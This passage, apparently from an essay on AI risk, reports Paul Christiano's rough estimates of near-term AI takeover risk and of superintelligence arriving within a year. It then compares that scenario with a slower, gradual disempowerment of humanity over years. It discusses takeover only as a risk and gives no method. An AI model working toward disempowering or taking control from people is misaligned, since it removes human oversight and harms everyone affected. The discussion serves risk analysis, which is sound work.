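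Christiano was more specific in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. These are one researcher's rough estimates.

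Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the current path leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything. Such systems would presumably have global awareness. He is therefore worried about the near term because he thinks AI may soon meet this demanding requirement, not because he has found a threat that requires less.

If he is roughly right, a low-awareness threat would need about a 10% chance of permanently disempowering humanity within a year to be as likely as the takeover he fears. Gradual disempowerment could hardly reach 10% in a year, because people would still have most of the skills and institutions they need to reverse it. Over twenty years, a slow loss of control has time to become permanent, so the comparison depends much more on whether people keep the ability to reverse it.
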